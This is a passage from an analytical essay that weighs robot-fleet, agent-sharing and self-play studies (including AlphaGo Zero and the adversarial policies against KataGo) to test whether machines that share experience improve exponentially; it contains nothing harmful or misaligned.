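| Stool assembly | 22 | – | – | 30 | 9 | 8 |

From four robots upward, failures on phone charging halved with each doubling of the fleet. Clothes folding improved faster, and flower arrangement had almost no room to improve. On stool assembly, going from 8 to 16 robots removed 21 failures, but going from 16 to 32 removed only one. The smaller gain could reflect a real limit or chance. If the second doubling had halved the failure rate, a result at least this flat would turn up about one time in six.

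On every task, the policy from the smallest fleet did worse than the policy it started from. The drops on flowers, clothes and the stool are small enough to be chance, but those on the two phone tasks are not. Phone charging fell from 60 to 40 percent with two robots, and phone packaging fell from 79 to 51 percent with four. Yu and colleagues suggest that a small fleet's successes are too uniform to cover all the ways the policy fails. Part of the steep curve for phone packaging is therefore recovery from the damage done by training. By the inverse rule, a fleet needs about ten robots to match the policy it started from.

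The same danger was more extreme in the earlier training on human corrections. When the corrections came from a single robot, success on stool assembly fell from 63.3 to 1.7 percent, possibly because the policy overfit to one robot and one operator. This suggests that the variety of experience matters as well as the quantity. Comparing fleet sizes cannot separate the two effects, because 96 robots supply 24 times as much experience as 4 robots and 24 times as many different machines. Separating them would require running 4 robots for 24 times as long.

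### A test for compounding

Ability on phone packaging, measured as 1 divided by the error rate, rose in proportion to the number of robots, much faster than the 0.3 power typical of language models. But each halving of the error rate took twice as many extra robots as the one before. Going from 4 robots to 8 took 4 more, and halving the error rate again from 96 robots would take another 96.

In the growth model, more robots have the same effect as more time, so if improvement were exponential, every four extra robots would cut failures by the same factor. Going from 4 to 8 robots cut failures from 59 to 35. At that rate, there would have been about 12 failures with 16 robots, fewer than 2 with 32 and none with 64, but the team counted 16, 9 and 6. Ability that rises in proportion to experience grows linearly, which is the borderline between gains that slow down and gains that compound.

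The model can also be used to estimate how much of this growth came from feedback. Only successful attempts supply actions to imitate. As the policy's success rate improved from 79.2 to 98.3 percent, the share of usable attempts rose by a factor of 1.24, and even a perfect policy would have raised it by a factor of only 1.26. Over the same range, ability rose by a factor of 12.5, from one failure in about 5 attempts to one in 60. This gives a feedback exponent g of about 0.09. Combined with the slope of 0.99 across fleet sizes, that implies a learning exponent of about 0.9. Exponential growth would then require a g of about 1.1, meaning that each doubling of reliability would have to slightly more than double the flow of useful experience. But a policy that already succeeds 98 percent of the time can hardly succeed more often.

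A better policy could also raise the number of attempts per hour, since it hesitates less and rarely reaches the time limit. The speed of the arms and the time a person needs to reset the scene limit this gain. If improvement had doubled the number of attempts per hour, which is about the largest such effect that other robot studies report, the estimate of g would rise to 0.36, still far below the 1.4 that exponential growth would then require.

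The true feedback may be weaker than 0.09, because the software also uses failures to determine what to search for, and failures became about twelve times rarer as the policy improved. A nearly perfect policy produces mostly successes, which do little to improve it further.

Each training run took seven to eight hours, and the team tested the policy once learning had levelled off, whereas a compounding process would have kept accelerating. One likely reason it levelled off is that the system discarded old attempts. There was one training process for every four robots, and each process kept only its most recent 350,000 video frames, or roughly 100 phone-packaging attempts. Once that limit was reached, the stock of experience stopped growing, at a size proportional to the number of robots. This has the same effect as old data losing its value as fast as new data arrives.

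The fleets of different sizes trained in separate runs from the same starting point, so the curve shows how final performance depends on the number of robots. Lipson's claim is about how a single fleet would improve over successive rounds, which the curve doesn't measure. A direct test would start a second run from the 98.3 percent policy and measure whether the remaining failures fell faster than failures did in the first run.

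The amount of human work also grows with the fleet. In the 96-robot run, people had to judge whether each of the 9,834 attempts succeeded, carry out about as many resets, and monitor the robots for safety throughout. The loop saves skilled labor because nobody has to demonstrate or correct movements, and that makes it easier to scale. When fleets learned from human corrections instead, success on phone packaging was 65.0 percent with 8 robots and only 67.5 percent with 16, while success on stool assembly fell from 80.0 to 63.3 percent. Yu and colleagues suggest that human operators' limited capacity may be one reason. But the 96-robot loop still needs a person for every attempt, so it can expand only as fast as whoever runs it hires people or automates their work.

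### Other robot fleets

In *SOP*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2026) had fleets of one, two or four robots restock grocery shelves for three hours while people stepped in to correct them. They recorded how long each fleet took to reach 80 percent success.

| Robots | Success after 3 hours | Minutes to reach 80% | Speed-up | Total robot-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.5% | 173.6 | 1 | 174 |
| 2 | 88.7% | 126.5 | 1.4 | 253 |
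| 4 | 92.5% | 71.7 | 2.4 | 287 |

Four robots were 2.4 times as fast as one, so they used 65 percent more robot time to reach the same level. Pan and colleagues call this scaling "near-linear", which overstates it. Failures at the end of the three hours were roughly inversely proportional to the 0.7 power of the number of robots, a slower decline than on phone packaging. Some of the shortfall may be due to the training computers, since all three fleets apparently had the same four processors. The researchers leave open whether the speed-up would continue in much larger fleets.

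In a larger experiment with ten robots, their method roughly doubled the number of attempts per hour compared with the policies the robots started from, not counting the time people spent on resets. When folding laundry, for example, the robots no longer missed their grip on the cloth again and again. The higher estimate of g above is based on this gain. Such a gain can happen only once or twice before the arms reach their top speed.

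The same robotics company, AgiBot, also took part in a study of 16 robots that shared one policy for eight tasks. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) first trained the policy on stored data, then let the fleet practice for four hours, collecting about 60 robot-hours of experience. The average score, which gives partial credit for completed steps, rose from 0.88 to 0.95. Nearly all of the gain came from four long tasks, such as brewing tea and mixing a cocktail, where the average rose from 0.79 to 0.91. The grocery tasks were already near their ceiling. People again intervened when a robot needed correction. The study shows that pooled practice helps, but it did not vary the size of the fleet, so it does not show how the benefit grows with the number of robots. Attempts at the long tasks, which typically take three to five minutes, became about 24 seconds shorter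 than under the original policy, which would let the robots collect data slightly faster, but far from twice as fast.

### Vehicle fleets

Published curves for vehicles, like the Waymo study's, are based on recordings of human drivers. They can show what a larger fleet would gain from its extra data, but not whether better software leads to better data.

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models at the chipmaker NVIDIA on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving. The models predicted from camera images where the car would be three seconds later. Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the average error from 93.6 to 91.2 centimeters. By the team's fitted curve, a further improvement of 1 percent would take about 4,000 more hours, 3 percent about 29,000 and 5 percent about 273,000. The amount of data needed rises so steeply because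 the curve levels off at an error only about 7 percent below the one already reached. The models may need even more data than this, since earlier versions of the curve had mostly underestimated the amount.

A large fleet could easily supply these hours. At 35 miles per hour, the 1.5 million miles a day reported for Tesla's early Autopilot cars would add up to 273,000 hours in less than a week. A model that can make use of the hours is harder to come by. Naumann and colleagues found that a larger network needed about 3,000 hours to match the best result a smaller one reached with 8,192.

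Better predictions did not always lead to better driving. The same team put its models in control of a simulated car on two highway routes and measured how far the car went before leaving the road. The distance increased as the training data grew to 256 hours, then stayed at around one kilometer with more data, although the prediction error kept falling. Neither a larger planning network nor altered training images removed the plateau.

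Baniodeh and colleagues found no such plateau in Waymo's simulated driving, although their fitted curve approaches a floor. They counted a drive as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than a human driver. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because Waymo's models received a processed description of the road and surrounding traffic instead of raw images, and the test scenarios were more varied. The Waymo team also increased model size and data together, while the NVIDIA plateau appeared as data increased.

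Naumann and colleagues attribute their plateau partly to the kind of data they used. Human drivers rarely drift toward the edge of the road, so their driving provides few examples of how to recover, and a small error can take a model trained on it into unfamiliar situations. They suggest adding examples of recovery from near-failures. Robot fleets that learn from their own attempts collect such examples as they work, and Pan and colleagues compared the effect of this kind of data with that of more demonstrations. Another 80 hours of human demonstrations raised one of their policies from 57.6 to 61.2 percent success, whereas three hours of practice with corrections raised it from 57.1 to 80.0 percent. In the growth model, learning from such practice raises k, the rate at which one machine gathers useful data, but not the feedback exponent.

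## Language-model agents that share answers, notes and code

A language model's record of an attempt is text that any other language model can read, whereas a robot's records are of limited use to a robot with a different body. For many tasks a program can also check the result, so nobody has to judge each attempt or reset a scene. In both respects, Lipson's claim fits language models better than robots. In this section, an agent is a language model together with the program that runs it and gives it tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

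Agents can share answers, code or notes, and each affects the receiving agent differently. Training on other agents' answers changes the model's weights. Adopting another agent's code improvements changes the program around the model. The agent reads notes while it works on a new task, and they change neither the weights nor the program.

### Shared answers

In *Sharing is Caring*, Amico, Andrade and colleagues (2025) trained eight copies of a small language model together, each with 0.5 billion weights. The copies practiced on puzzles in nine areas, such as arithmetic, logic and calendar dates. A program produced unlimited new puzzles, and a verifier, a program that decides whether an answer is correct, usually gave a reward of 1 or 0. Each round of the method, called SAPO, goes as follows.

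1. Each model receives a few puzzles and writes eight answers to each.
2. It sends the puzzles, their correct solutions and its own answers to the other models as plain text.
3. It puts together eight training items, each made up of one puzzle and eight answers to it. Some items are its own, and it picks the rest at random from what the others sent.
4. Training makes answers that scored above the average for their puzzle more likely and the others less likely. The model treats borrowed answers as if it had written them itself.

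The team ran this for 2,000 rounds with different amounts of borrowing and added up the rewards of all eight models.

| Borrowed items, out of 8 | Total reward | Compared with no sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 562 | 1 |
| 2 | 854 | 1.5 times |
| 4 | 1,093 | 1.9 times |
| 6 | 946 | 1.7 times |

A good idea found by one model could spread quickly. For example, the models picked up the answer format that the verifier expected almost at once, so the team dropped a separate reward for it. But with six borrowed items, the average reward repeatedly rose steeply and then fell. Amico and colleagues suggest that this happened because the better models were learning too much from the answers of worse ones, and because the models were taking more from the common pool than they put in.

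Part of the gain probably comes from filtering. If all eight answers to a puzzle are right, or all are wrong, none is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from them. Models that shared could discard such puzzles from the pool before choosing what to train on, but models that worked alone had to train on everything they wrote.

Suppose a quarter of all puzzles are useful, meaning that they produce a mix of right and wrong answers. A model that works alone then gets 2 useful items per round. With two borrowed items it gets about 3.5, and with four it gets about 5. With six, each model attempts only two puzzles, so the other seven models together supply only 3.5 useful items for six places, and the total drops to about 4. These totals rank the four settings in the same order as the measured rewards, and the ranking is the same for any share of useful puzzles between a fifth and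 a third. The filter alone could explain why borrowing four items worked best. A fairer baseline would let a lone model write extra answers and throw away the uninformative ones. Sharing did save work, however, because models that borrowed four items wrote half as many answers as models that worked alone.

Total reward also mixes learning speed with final ability, since a model that learns sooner collects more reward even if it ends at the same level. The team varied how much the models shared but always used eight of them, so the experiment doesn't show what adding more would do.

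Thousands of volunteers then ran the method on their own computers in an open trial. A central judge gave each model puzzles and compared models that shared with models of the same type that trained alone. The 0.5-billion-weight model did significantly better with sharing after about 175 rounds. A stronger model with 0.6 billion weights did about equally well either way, so access to a very large group was not enough to produce a gain. The trial did not filter shared answers, and uninformative ones filled much of the pool. Amico and colleagues think that better selection might have helped the stronger model too.

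### A fairer comparison

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of different models on 7,500 mathematics problems. For a fairer comparison, they also trained each model alone and let it write twice as many answers, so that it learned from as much material as a model with a partner. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics tests, in percent.

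| Model | Partner | Before training | Alone, double answers | Simple sharing | Corrected sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.5 | 69.1 | 58.3 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B | 78.9 | 79.9 | 69.1 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.8 | 46.5 | 42.5 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 41.2 | 57.5 | 52.6 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 41.2 | 57.5 | 52.6 | 59.7 |
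| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Base | 28.9 | 33.4 | 29.4 | 39.0 |

Simple sharing was worse than working alone in every case, and left two of the models worse than when they started. Training on an answer that is typical of one model can harm another model that would almost never write anything like it. The corrected method judges answers against a baseline adjusted to the learner's ability, gives more weight to answers from a stronger partner, and limits the influence of answers the learner would almost never produce. Models from different families also divide text into tokens differently, and *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) points out that they need a translation step before they can exchange experience.

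With the corrections, sharing beat solitary training by 3.6 percentage points on average. The gain depends somewhat on the baseline. Qwen3-4B reached 71.7 percent alone with another standard training method and half as many answers, and compared with that result, its gain from sharing would be 3.8 points instead of 6.4. The stronger partner in each pair also improved, so the benefit was not only a weak model catching up. The 1.7-billion-weight model had a higher success rate than its larger partner on 8.4 percent of the problems the team analyzed.

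These gains do not appear to grow with the number of models trained together, though the evidence is limited. When Zhang and colleagues trained three models together, each scored 1.6 to 1.9 points higher than it did when trained alone with three times as many answers. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which was used in both experiments, scored 49.3 percent when trained with one larger model and 48.7 percent with two smaller ones. The team has not tried training more than three models together.

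One result does point to feedback. When the larger model stayed fixed during training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base reached 45.2 percent, slightly less than it did alone. When both models kept learning, it reached 49.3 percent. An improving partner was more useful than a fixed one, which makes this kind of learning self-amplifying in the ordinary sense. Final scores alone can't show whether the improvement also sped up.

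### Shared changes to code

What an agent can do also depends on the program around its model, which sets the instructions, the tools and the order of work. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system from 2025, improves this program automatically. A coding agent rewrites its own code, and the new version joins an archive if it works. The system then picks an agent from the archive to rewrite itself. The branches of the resulting family tree never exchange anything, so a useful tool invented in one branch can disappear when that branch dies out.

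*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) lets the branches learn from one another. The models' weights never change. Each round has four steps.

1. The system picks two agents from the archive. It ranks them by performance × √novelty, where performance is the share of tasks an agent solves, and novelty is how much its set of solved tasks differs from those of the four agents most like it. An agent with a performance of 0.5 and a novelty of 0.16 scores 0.20, which puts it ahead of one with 0.6 and 0.09, which scores 0.18.
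2. For each agent, the system gathers its past code changes, its attempt at a task it has not solved, the log of that attempt and the test result. Both agents receive both sets of records.
3. A language model studies the records and proposes changes, and each agent edits its own code accordingly.
4. The system tests the two new agents and adds them to the archive if they work.

The baseline was the team's own version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which one agent at a time rewrote itself using only its own records. It ran for twice as many rounds, so that both methods produced the same number of agents. The tests were SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

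| | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 38.2% |
| Best agent without sharing | 56.7% | 68.3% |
| Best agent with sharing | 71.0% | 88.3% |

The agents' histories suggest that sharing helped by bringing together tools invented in different branches. Weng and colleagues identified nine new tools that drove the improvement on SWE-bench Verified. The best agent with sharing had eight of them, and the best without sharing had five. Agents in the run without sharing also invented the other four, but in branches that its best agent did not descend from. The best agent with sharing combined work from 17 earlier agents, compared with 9 for the best without sharing.

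In another test, the team planted a bug in an agent's code. Agents that shared repaired it in 1.4 rounds on average, compared with 5 rounds for agents that worked alone. The gap is less surprising given that the sharing agent's partner was a related agent without the bug, whose records could show what working code did.

The exact size of the gain is uncertain. The Polyglot scores are 53 and 41 out of 60 exercises, a gap between these two agents that is unlikely to be due to chance. But the comparison appears to rest on one run of each method, which cost about $13,000 on SWE-bench Verified, so it is hard to know how much the results would vary between runs. The two SWE-bench scores may also come from different sets of tasks. A score of 71.0 percent is possible on the benchmark's 500 tasks (355 solved) but not on 60 tasks, while 56.7 percent is possible on 60 tasks (34 solved) but not on 500.

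Each group had only two members, so the experiment compares sharing with no sharing but can't show whether larger groups would improve faster.

It is also hard to tell whether the gains sped up. They plausibly could, since the agents edit their own code and a better programmer should make better edits. Weng and colleagues observed faster progress in the middle and later rounds, and suggest that self-improvement grows stronger as the archive fills with different ideas. But both methods switched to a stronger underlying model partway through. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the code for the first two thirds of the SWE-bench run and the first half of the Polyglot run, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rest. Scores would have risen at the switch even if the agents' programs had stopped improving.

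Both methods made the switch at the same stage, so it doesn't explain the gap between them. It also doesn't explain all of the rise, because the best agent's program beat the starting program when the team ran both with the same model, as they did with several GPT and Claude models. The team could find out whether progress accelerated by scoring every agent in the archive with one fixed model and plotting the results in order.

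### Shared notes

Notes are the easiest thing for agents to share, because they require no training and no changes to code. An agent writes down what happened in a task, or a lesson from it, and other agents look up notes that seem relevant to their own tasks.

The clearest example of a linear speed-up comes from the memory-chip maker Kioxia. In *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (Yamanaka, Miyashita and colleagues, 2026), ten agents answered 50 questions each while sharing a memory of successful attempts and general rules. By the end, their success rate was 0.62, which a single agent needed 500 questions to reach.

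The design almost guarantees this result. The single agent worked through the same 500 questions in the same interleaved order, and the researchers tracked whichever sharing agent answered last in each round, after the others had stored their notes. The two agents therefore ended with nearly the same memory. The ten sharing agents also apparently answered the same 50 questions in different orders, so an agent could look up answers that others had already stored. The experiment shows that copies of a model can use one another's notes as well as they use their own, which the growth model assumes when it multiplies time by N. It doesn't show how much additional notes would help.

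Three larger studies tested shared notes on new tasks.

*XferAgent* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) stored lessons from successes and failures in a network of related notes. Each agent combined its own notes with those of others and favored notes that had preceded good results for other agents.

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ShareMem, a system in which agents that work for different people share procedures but keep each person's preferences private. For example, one employee's agent can learn from another's how to structure a program without adopting the other employee's rules for naming files.

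Kim, He and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, built a shared store for a varied population of agents, with 35 to 37 contributing records and 34 using them. The store holds short excerpts from successful attempts, so an agent in the middle of a task can search for a situation like its own and see what another agent did next.

| System | Test | Without shared notes | With shared notes |
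|---|---|---|---|
| XferAgent | GAIA, research questions that need tools | 48.2% | 52.2% |
| ShareMem | Mind2Web, steps on websites | 43.1% | 47.2% |
| Transactive Memory | ALFWorld, household tasks in text | 47.1% | 55.1% |
| Transactive Memory | WebArena, tasks on websites | 18.2% | 20.5% |

The ShareMem baseline could use its own notes, while the other baselines had none. A ranking method that learned which records were useful raised the ALFWorld result further, to 64.3 percent, but made little difference on WebArena.

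Most of these gains are small, and some could be due to chance. The XferAgent result amounts to 12 more correct answers out of 301. In a later check on 45 other questions, Li and colleagues changed two settings in ways that turned out not to affect which notes the agent received. Accuracy still fell from 57.8 percent to between 46.7 and 51.1 percent, which gives an idea of how much scores can vary by chance.

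Notes can also make an agent perform worse. With the GPT-5.6 Luna model, all five memory systems that Li and colleagues compared with XferAgent on GAIA scored lower than an agent with no memory. XferAgent also scored lower, at 46.8 percent, when it could use only its own notes, but it scored 50.8 percent with only other agents' notes.

One reason may be that notes are too closely tied to the tasks they came from. Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026), in *Break It Down, Pass It On*, tested this with 11 models, each reusing its own notes. When each note summed up a whole task, average success fell by 1.2 points with plain-text notes and by 4.1 points with notes written as code. When each note covered only one part of a task, success rose by 1.9 and 0.5 points respectively. Tasks that have little in common overall often share parts, such as logging in or finding a file. The short stretches that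 Kim and colleagues stored fit this pattern. Agents on ALFWorld reached about 60 percent even when they could retrieve records only from other types of task.

### Contributors and the size of the pool

Li and colleagues came closest to measuring how the benefit of sharing grows with the number of agents. Two, four or eight agents each wrote notes on 20 questions, and one agent then used all the notes to answer 60 new questions. It scored 40.4 percent with two contributors, 47.2 percent with four and 55.0 percent with eight.

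Each doubling therefore added about 7 or 8 points, with no sign of levelling off. In terms of the growth model, the error rate fell roughly in inverse proportion to the 0.2 power of the number of contributors. At that rate, halving the errors would take about 30 times as many contributors. The estimate is very rough, because 60 questions is a small test and the noise in the earlier check was as large as the gain from a doubling.

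As in the robot fleets, more contributing agents also meant more experience, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The agents also drew their questions from a pool of only 105. On average, two agents would cover 36 different questions, four would cover 60, eight would cover 86 and sixteen would cover about 101, so another doubling would mostly repeat questions the agents had already tried.

Kim and colleagues varied the number of records while keeping the mix of contributors the same. On ALFWorld, success rose steadily as the store grew from 10 percent to 100 percent of its full size. On WebArena, success dipped at half size and then recovered to 20.9 percent. The researchers suggest that a medium-sized store has enough records to include one that looks relevant, but not enough to include a good match. The dip may also be noise, since there were only 88 test tasks.

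The variety of shared records seems to matter more than their number. Three contributors supplied 98.6 percent of the ALFWorld store, but the other 31 supplied nearly a third of the records agents retrieved. Additional contributors may therefore help more than their share of the data suggests, provided they differ from one another.

A larger pool can also be worse than a smaller one. Hu and colleagues used three methods to build shared pools from the same coding sessions and tested each pool on three sets of tasks.

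| How the pool was built | Notes in the pool | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent edits its notes, then the system edits the shared pool | 40, 17 and 1 | 69.3 |
| The system edits the shared pool directly | 67, 79 and 82 | 65.6 |
| The system only adds notes | 462, 467 and 493 | 65.7 |

The highest single score, 71.7, came with a shared pool of one note. An agent could read only five notes at a time, so near-duplicates may have taken the place of more useful ones. The comparison is partly confounded, because the method that only added notes also wrote them without looking at the existing pool. The methods stored the same experience in different ways, so the comparison doesn't show that more experience is harmful. It does show that the number of stored notes is a poor measure of D, the useful data in the growth model.

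### Gains over time

Sharing helps most when agents have little relevant experience of their own. Hu and colleagues divided the same website tasks among 20 simulated users in different ways. When users had no experience of the websites they were tested on, sharing raised success by 4.1 points. When their own notes covered about half of the cases, the gain was 1.3 points, and when their notes covered nearly all of them, sharing lowered success by 0.1 points. Sharing gave these agents early access to lessons they would later have learned for themselves, so its benefit fades as they gain experience.

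The benefit of sharing also depends on the quality of the experience. The gains above came from human demonstrations. When Hu and colleagues replaced these with agents' own attempts, success fell by 5.9 points with sharing but by only 1.5 points without it. That 4.4-point difference is about as large as the whole benefit of sharing in the main test. Lipson's claim is about machines that learn from each other's experience, which in this experiment was much less useful than human experience.

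Li and colleagues gave agents the same 165 questions three times. The agents had solved 93 of them after the first pass, 112 after the second and 123 after the third. They solved 26 percent of the remaining questions on the second pass and 21 percent on the third, so progress slowed, though the remaining questions were presumably harder. Some of the progress may have come from trying again, because the study did not give agents without memory three attempts for comparison. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) reports that gains can even reverse in teams of agents. Its own memory design kept its gains over long series of tasks, but performance with other designs was more likely to decay.

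The transactive memory study allows a rough estimate of feedback. Kim and colleagues found that records from stronger agents were not significantly more useful than records from weaker ones, so, as with the robots, the main reason a more capable agent would contribute more is that it succeeds more often. If success rises from 47 to 64 percent, each attempt yields 1.37 times as many usable records on average, while ability (1/error) rises by a factor of 1.48. That gives a feedback exponent g of about 0.8, much higher than for the phone-packing robots, because these agents had more room to improve their success rate. With a learning exponent of about 0.2, as in the XferAgent test, exponential growth would require a g of about 5.

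## Self-play with an exact referee: Go and formal proof

In self-play, a system produces its own experience by playing against copies of itself. A program that learns Go this way meets a stronger opponent every time it improves, whereas the tasks that the robots and language-model agents practiced in the last two sections got no harder. AlphaGo Zero, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind presented in October 2017, is the strongest historical case for machine-generated experience.

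### A search that teaches a network

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network, which takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move and a forecast of who will win. The network starts with random weights and trains without any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learns.

1. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of play until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the result counts toward every move on the way there.
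2. The simulations favor moves that have led to good positions, moves that the network considers likely, and moves that the search has rarely tried. Better moves therefore attract more simulations.
3. The program chooses its move according to the share of simulations that each move received. It does this for both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's shares, and its forecast closer to the actual result.
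5. The improved network guides the searches in later games.

For each position, training reduces the quantity

(z − v)² − Σ π·log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the result of the game (+1 or −1), v is the network's forecast, π is the search's share for a move and p is the network's probability for it. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 70 percent and move B 20 percent. The search discovers a strong reply to A, and 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations end up going through B. Training then pushes the network's probability for B toward 75 percent, so the next search starts with a better guess.

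The network can learn from the search because the search plays much better than the network alone. After 40 days of training, the full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, while the network without any search was rated 3,055. Taken literally, that gap means odds of about 200,000 to one in favor of the full program.

No human shows the program good moves, but the rules provide an outside signal because they determine which moves are legal and who has won. In principle they also determine the best move in every position, but working it out would take far more computing power than anyone has. A model that merely imitated its own moves would gain nothing, whereas here each search works out a little of what the rules imply, and the network stores it.

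A copy is also an opponent of the right strength. The result of a game between equals is as uncertain as a coin toss, so it carries one bit of information. If one player wins 99 percent of the time, the result carries only 0.08 bits on average. Similarly, the language models that shared puzzle answers got little information from puzzles they always or never solved.

### Forty days of Go

The first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After three hours, the program captured stones greedily, as human beginners do. Within a day it was beating a version of itself trained on human games, and after 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, which had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0.

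DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days, on 29 million games, and compared the result with earlier versions.

| Program | Learned from | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Human games, then self-play | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Human games, then self-play | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | Human games, then self-play | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | Self-play only | 5,185 |

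AlphaGo Zero also beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11, close to the 87 wins that the ratings predict.

Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, explain that each round makes the program slightly stronger, which improves the games it learns from. That process is self-amplifying in the ordinary sense, but the program's strength did not grow exponentially. Exponential growth would have raised its Elo rating by the same amount every hour, and the hourly gains instead shrank sharply. In its first 36 hours, the program went from playing random moves to surpassing AlphaGo Lee. Even counting only the climb above Crazy Stone, an older program rated about 1,900, it gained about 50 points an hour. A larger network, trained for 40 days, finished roughly 1,450 points above AlphaGo Lee. Even if that network took a week to pass AlphaGo Lee, it gained less than 2 points an hour after that.

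A stronger network did not generate games faster, because every move took 1,600 simulations at any strength. Any feedback in the growth model therefore had to come from the games becoming more useful.

### AlphaZero

The article that quoted Lipson conflates AlphaGo Zero with AlphaZero, a later program that learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar loop with fewer features specific to Go. AlphaZero allowed for draws and did not use the symmetry of the Go board. It also updated one network continually, whereas AlphaGo Zero used a new network to generate games only after that network had won more than 55 percent of 400 test games against the best one so far. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so what AlphaZero learned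 about chess did not help it with Go.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training. The finished program then played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing the rest. Much of the speed came from using 5,000 of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, to produce games in parallel, which fit more than two chip-years of play into the four hours.

In Go, AlphaZero won 60 games to 40 against the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) ranks AlphaZero slightly higher because of this result, but the match did not include the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for 40 days.

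### How strength grows with computation

Two studies of simpler games trained many programs with AlphaZero's method to measure how strength depends on computation. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) used Connect Four and Pentago, in which players try to line up pieces. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used Hex, in which players race to connect opposite sides of a board. In all three games, the best rating achieved with a given amount of training computation rose in proportion to the logarithm of that amount, until play was close to perfect.

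Since Elo is itself the logarithm of strength, strength grew as a power of computation.

| Game | Elo gain from ten times the computation | Exponent of strength | Computation needed to double strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 0.55 | 3.5 times as much |
| Hex | about 500 | about 1.3 | 1.7 times as much |

On fixed hardware, total computation grows in proportion to time, so strength also grows as a power of time. In the growth model, a·g is therefore below 1, even with any feedback from stronger opponents included.

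Strength in Hex meets the weaker condition for compounding, because the exponent is above 1 and each extra hour adds more strength than the one before. This depends on the scale. If ability were measured as the square root of strength, the exponent would be about 0.65 and each hour would add less than the one before. The growth is not exponential on either scale.

Jones offers a simple model of why strength might grow this way. A Hex program with twice its opponent's computation wins about two thirds of the time. The same would happen if each player drew one random number per unit of computation and the highest number won. If one player draws n numbers and the other draws m, the highest is equally likely to be any of them, so the first player wins with probability n/(n + m). In this model, strength is the number of draws, and earlier draws do not speed up later ones. Jones suggests that training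 might similarly build a pool of strategies in proportion to computation, but allows that the match could be a coincidence.

The power laws describe the best programs from many runs with networks of different sizes. A single Hex run followed an S-shaped curve, from random play up to a plateau, and getting past the plateau required starting again with a larger network. The early bend in such a curve could contain brief exponential growth, though neither study reports any.

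Network size may also explain part of AlphaGo Zero's slowdown. Neumann and Gros point out that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero both improved very little over a long final stretch of training. If the scaling law for small games also holds for Go, DeepMind could have reached a higher rating with the same computation by training a network up to a hundred times larger.

Perfect play limits how strong a program can become in any game. The Connect Four programs came within 10 Elo points of a perfect solver, and then the trend ended. Nobody knows how much stronger perfect Go play would be than today's programs, although Husna and Müller (2024) have studied the gap on endgame puzzles whose best moves a program can compute.

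People have also improved the method between runs. When DeepMind trained different networks on the same set of AlphaGo Zero's games, a newer design added more than 600 Elo points, and merging two networks into one added about 600 more. KataGo is an open-source Go program that uses AlphaZero's method. Its developers report that improvements to training let a run begun in December 2019 overtake an earlier 19-day run in 12 to 14 days. The newer run needed most of its remaining time, about four and a half months, to get more than 700 points ahead. Comparing the best Go programs from one year to the next therefore mixes the effects of self-play with those of human research and additional hardware. If computation grows exponentially over the years, strength will too, even if it grows only as a power of computation.

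### Strategies that beat superhuman programs

Elo ratings assume that a player who beats a strong opponent will also beat weaker ones. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an exception, an adversary trained only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could look up KataGo's likely replies during its search, and it learned only from its own moves. With less than 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo, it won more than 97 percent of games against a superhuman version. The usual formula would put the adversary about 600 points above KataGo, but amateur players could beat the adversary.

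The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring, because KataGo does not detect the danger in time. More search helps only partly. The adversary still won 72 percent of games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, far more than it needs to surpass the best humans. Human experts have learned the trick and used it to beat several programs. According to the website *Adversarial policies in Go*, it also works against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and FineArt, among others.

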